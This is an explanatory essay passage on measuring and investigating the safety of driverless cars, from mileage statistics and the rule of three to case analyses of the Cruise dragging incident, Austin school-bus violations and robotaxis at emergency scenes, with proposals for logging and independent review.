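Driverless cars often have no passenger to be hurt, which also makes it harder to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car, compared with 66% of human-driver crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, though occupied cars may also drive at different times and on different routes.

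Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the objection that empty cars explain the overall result, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the planner favours passengers still needs the number of injuries per mile driven with a passenger on board.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet provides little evidence about them. If the true death rate is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. After $n$ miles without a death, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. If human driving causes 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, showing that a fleet is no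 worse requires

$$n=\frac{3}{1.25/100{,}000{,}000}=240\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles, and two would raise it to about 500 million.

Waymo has driven more than 240 million miles, but it says this is not enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The units also differ. A figure of 1.25 is based on people killed, while Waymo's comparisons are based on vehicles in crashes, and a two-car crash that kills one person involves two vehicles. Waymo warns that confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

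Waymo's total also combines many software versions. If a developer changed its rule for passing cyclists last month, its cars drove nearly all of their miles under the old rule.

To assess a single manoeuvre, the evaluator needs to count how many times cars perform it instead of how many miles they drive. In the cyclist example, the close pass causes 24 collisions with cyclists per million passes. By the rule of three, 125,000 passes without a collision would be enough to rule out a rate that high. The evaluator can't tell from Waymo's mileage how many cyclists its cars have passed.

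Measuring the gap gives an answer much sooner. If the gaps vary with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, 400 passes are enough to estimate the average to within about 3 centimetres. An evaluator could detect that an update had moved cars 10 centimetres closer to cyclists long before anyone was hurt. But the gap is only a substitute for injury, so someone still has to establish how much a smaller gap raises the risk.

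### The Cruise car that pulled over

Crash rates also reveal little about why a car did something dangerous. A single well-documented failure can be more informative, because the evaluator can ask whether the car failed to perceive something, followed a bad rule, or lacked an exception to a good one.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped, but its software did not detect that she was trapped underneath. The car then followed an instruction to pull over after a collision, reached 7 mph and dragged her 20 feet.

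The car's perception clearly failed. According to FreightWaves, Carnegie Mellon researchers found that the car lost track of the pedestrian after hitting her. They also found that it had missed chances to avoid the impact because it did not recognise that someone in the next lane was about to be struck.

The pull-over rule is sensible after most collisions, since a car left in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. German law similarly requires a car in difficulty to stop in the safest possible place. But moving is safe only if nobody is under the car. Suppose staying put carries a 1% chance of a rear-end collision with severity 0.3, for a risk of 0.003. If dragging a trapped person has severity 1, moving is more dangerous once the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.3%. When a car has just hit a pedestrian and can't locate her, its software should use a far higher probability than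 that.

The missing exception was therefore something like "after hitting a person, do not move until someone has confirmed where she is". This would have prevented the dragging even with the same perception failure, provided the car had registered that it hit a person. Better tracking might also have prevented it, but only if the tracking had worked.

### School buses in Austin

In December 2025, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. FreightWaves reports that five of these violations came after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. It describes a car that slowed for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, then drove on while a child was still in the road.

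The car probably detected the bus, since it slowed. It may still have missed the stop arm, which would be a perception failure. Or it may have treated the bus like any other stopped vehicle, which a car can pass once the way looks clear. In that case the general rule was reasonable but lacked an exception for school buses. Or the exception may have existed, but the software stopped applying it too early. The published account does not show which happened. Waymo could find out by rerunning the scene in simulation and giving the planner the stop arm's true position.

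The duty to stop for a school bus does not depend on how likely the car is to hit a child, so it should be a hard limit. If the planner weighs that duty against other goals, the car could pass the bus whenever the planner estimates that the road is clear enough.

The violation counts do not show whether the updates helped. If Waymo's cars met 1,400 stopped school buses before the updates and 500 afterwards, then 14 violations before and 5 after would be a failure rate of 1% in both periods. The district also needed the number of encounters. These violations do not affect Waymo's injury rate unless somebody is hurt.

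### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

Robotaxis have interfered with emergency crews in several ways. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief had documented 55 cases of interference that year. FreightWaves reports that robotaxis had stopped in front of fire stations, driven over hoses and frozen at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of such cases. His letter described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones.

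A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has probably failed to perceive or interpret them, but one that stops in front of an ambulance may have perceived everything correctly and followed a rule to stop when unsure. That rule protects the passengers and the people nearby, but it can endanger a patient waiting several streets away. None of the planners described so far includes that patient in its calculation. The car needs an exception that lets it clear the way, including by crossing a solid line or obeying a police officer's gesture. In the Cruise case, however, the car should have stayed still. No single default is safe in both situations, so the developer has to specify how the car tells them apart.

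Legal Reader reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Police officers trained for such cases soon moved it. In another incident, a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of Waymo cars standing at intersections with dark traffic lights, and some blocked emergency vehicles. Some human drivers handle a dark traffic light badly and others get through, but a fleet that follows one rule can fail everywhere at once, and a per-mile average doesn't show that.

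The harm from a blocked ambulance is also hard to establish. Legal Reader mentions a patient who died after a Cruise car delayed his ambulance, although investigators concluded that the car was not at fault. An evaluator should therefore treat each delay as a failure and record its length, without waiting for proof that it hurt someone.

### Keeping a record that others can check

To reconstruct a risk trade-off, an investigator needs to know what the software calculated as well as what the car did. The car should keep this information for every crash, near-crash, suspected rule violation and unplanned stop.

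| Question for the investigator | What the car should log |
|---|---|
| What did the car detect? | Sensor data, detected objects, predicted movements and the uncertainty of each |
| What else could it have done? | The other trajectories it considered, with each person's risk and any limit broken |
| Why did it choose this trajectory? | The weights, limits and exceptions in force, and the software version |
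| Who was exposed? | The type and position of each road user, and the number of passengers |
| Did anyone help remotely? | What the remote helper could see, what they authorised, and when |

The recording should continue until the car has come to rest and any emergency crew has finished with it, because the Cruise car did some of its worst damage after its first stop. If a learned policy does not compare trajectories, its developer should save the inputs and the exact version of the network, so that an investigator can rerun the scene with one detail changed.

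The car should log a random sample of ordinary manoeuvres as well as emergencies, because recording only emergencies would miss a small, steady shift of risk. The sample could include one in every hundred passes of a cyclist, for example, and each entry should give the gap, the speed and the risk the car calculated for each person. The company also needs to count passes, crossings and stopped school buses so that a regulator can calculate failure rates.

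Federal reporting falls well short of this. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading each crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. Companies also fill in basic fields differently. Jang found that Waymo entered "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "None" in the 2021 to 2024 data therefore returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from another company. A better form would require mileage with and without passengers, the injury severity and road-user type for each injured person, and a standard entry for driverless operation.

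Regulators also need evidence other than a company's written account. Cruise's reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and FreightWaves reports that Cruise later admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Honest descriptions can also mislead. The language model in Jang's study read only the operators' descriptions, and it identified 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party.

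An independent reviewer should have access to the original logs and rerun serious cases. For each one, the reviewer should state whether perception, a rule or a missing exception was at fault, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. If the company changes a rule in response, the reviewer should check the next few hundred encounters of the same kind and publish the results separately for each type of road user.

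The review also has to accept reports from outside the company. A car that fails to recognise a school bus's stop arm will not log a violation, because its software has not detected one. In Austin the school district counted the violations involving its buses, and in San Francisco the fire department kept the list of incidents.
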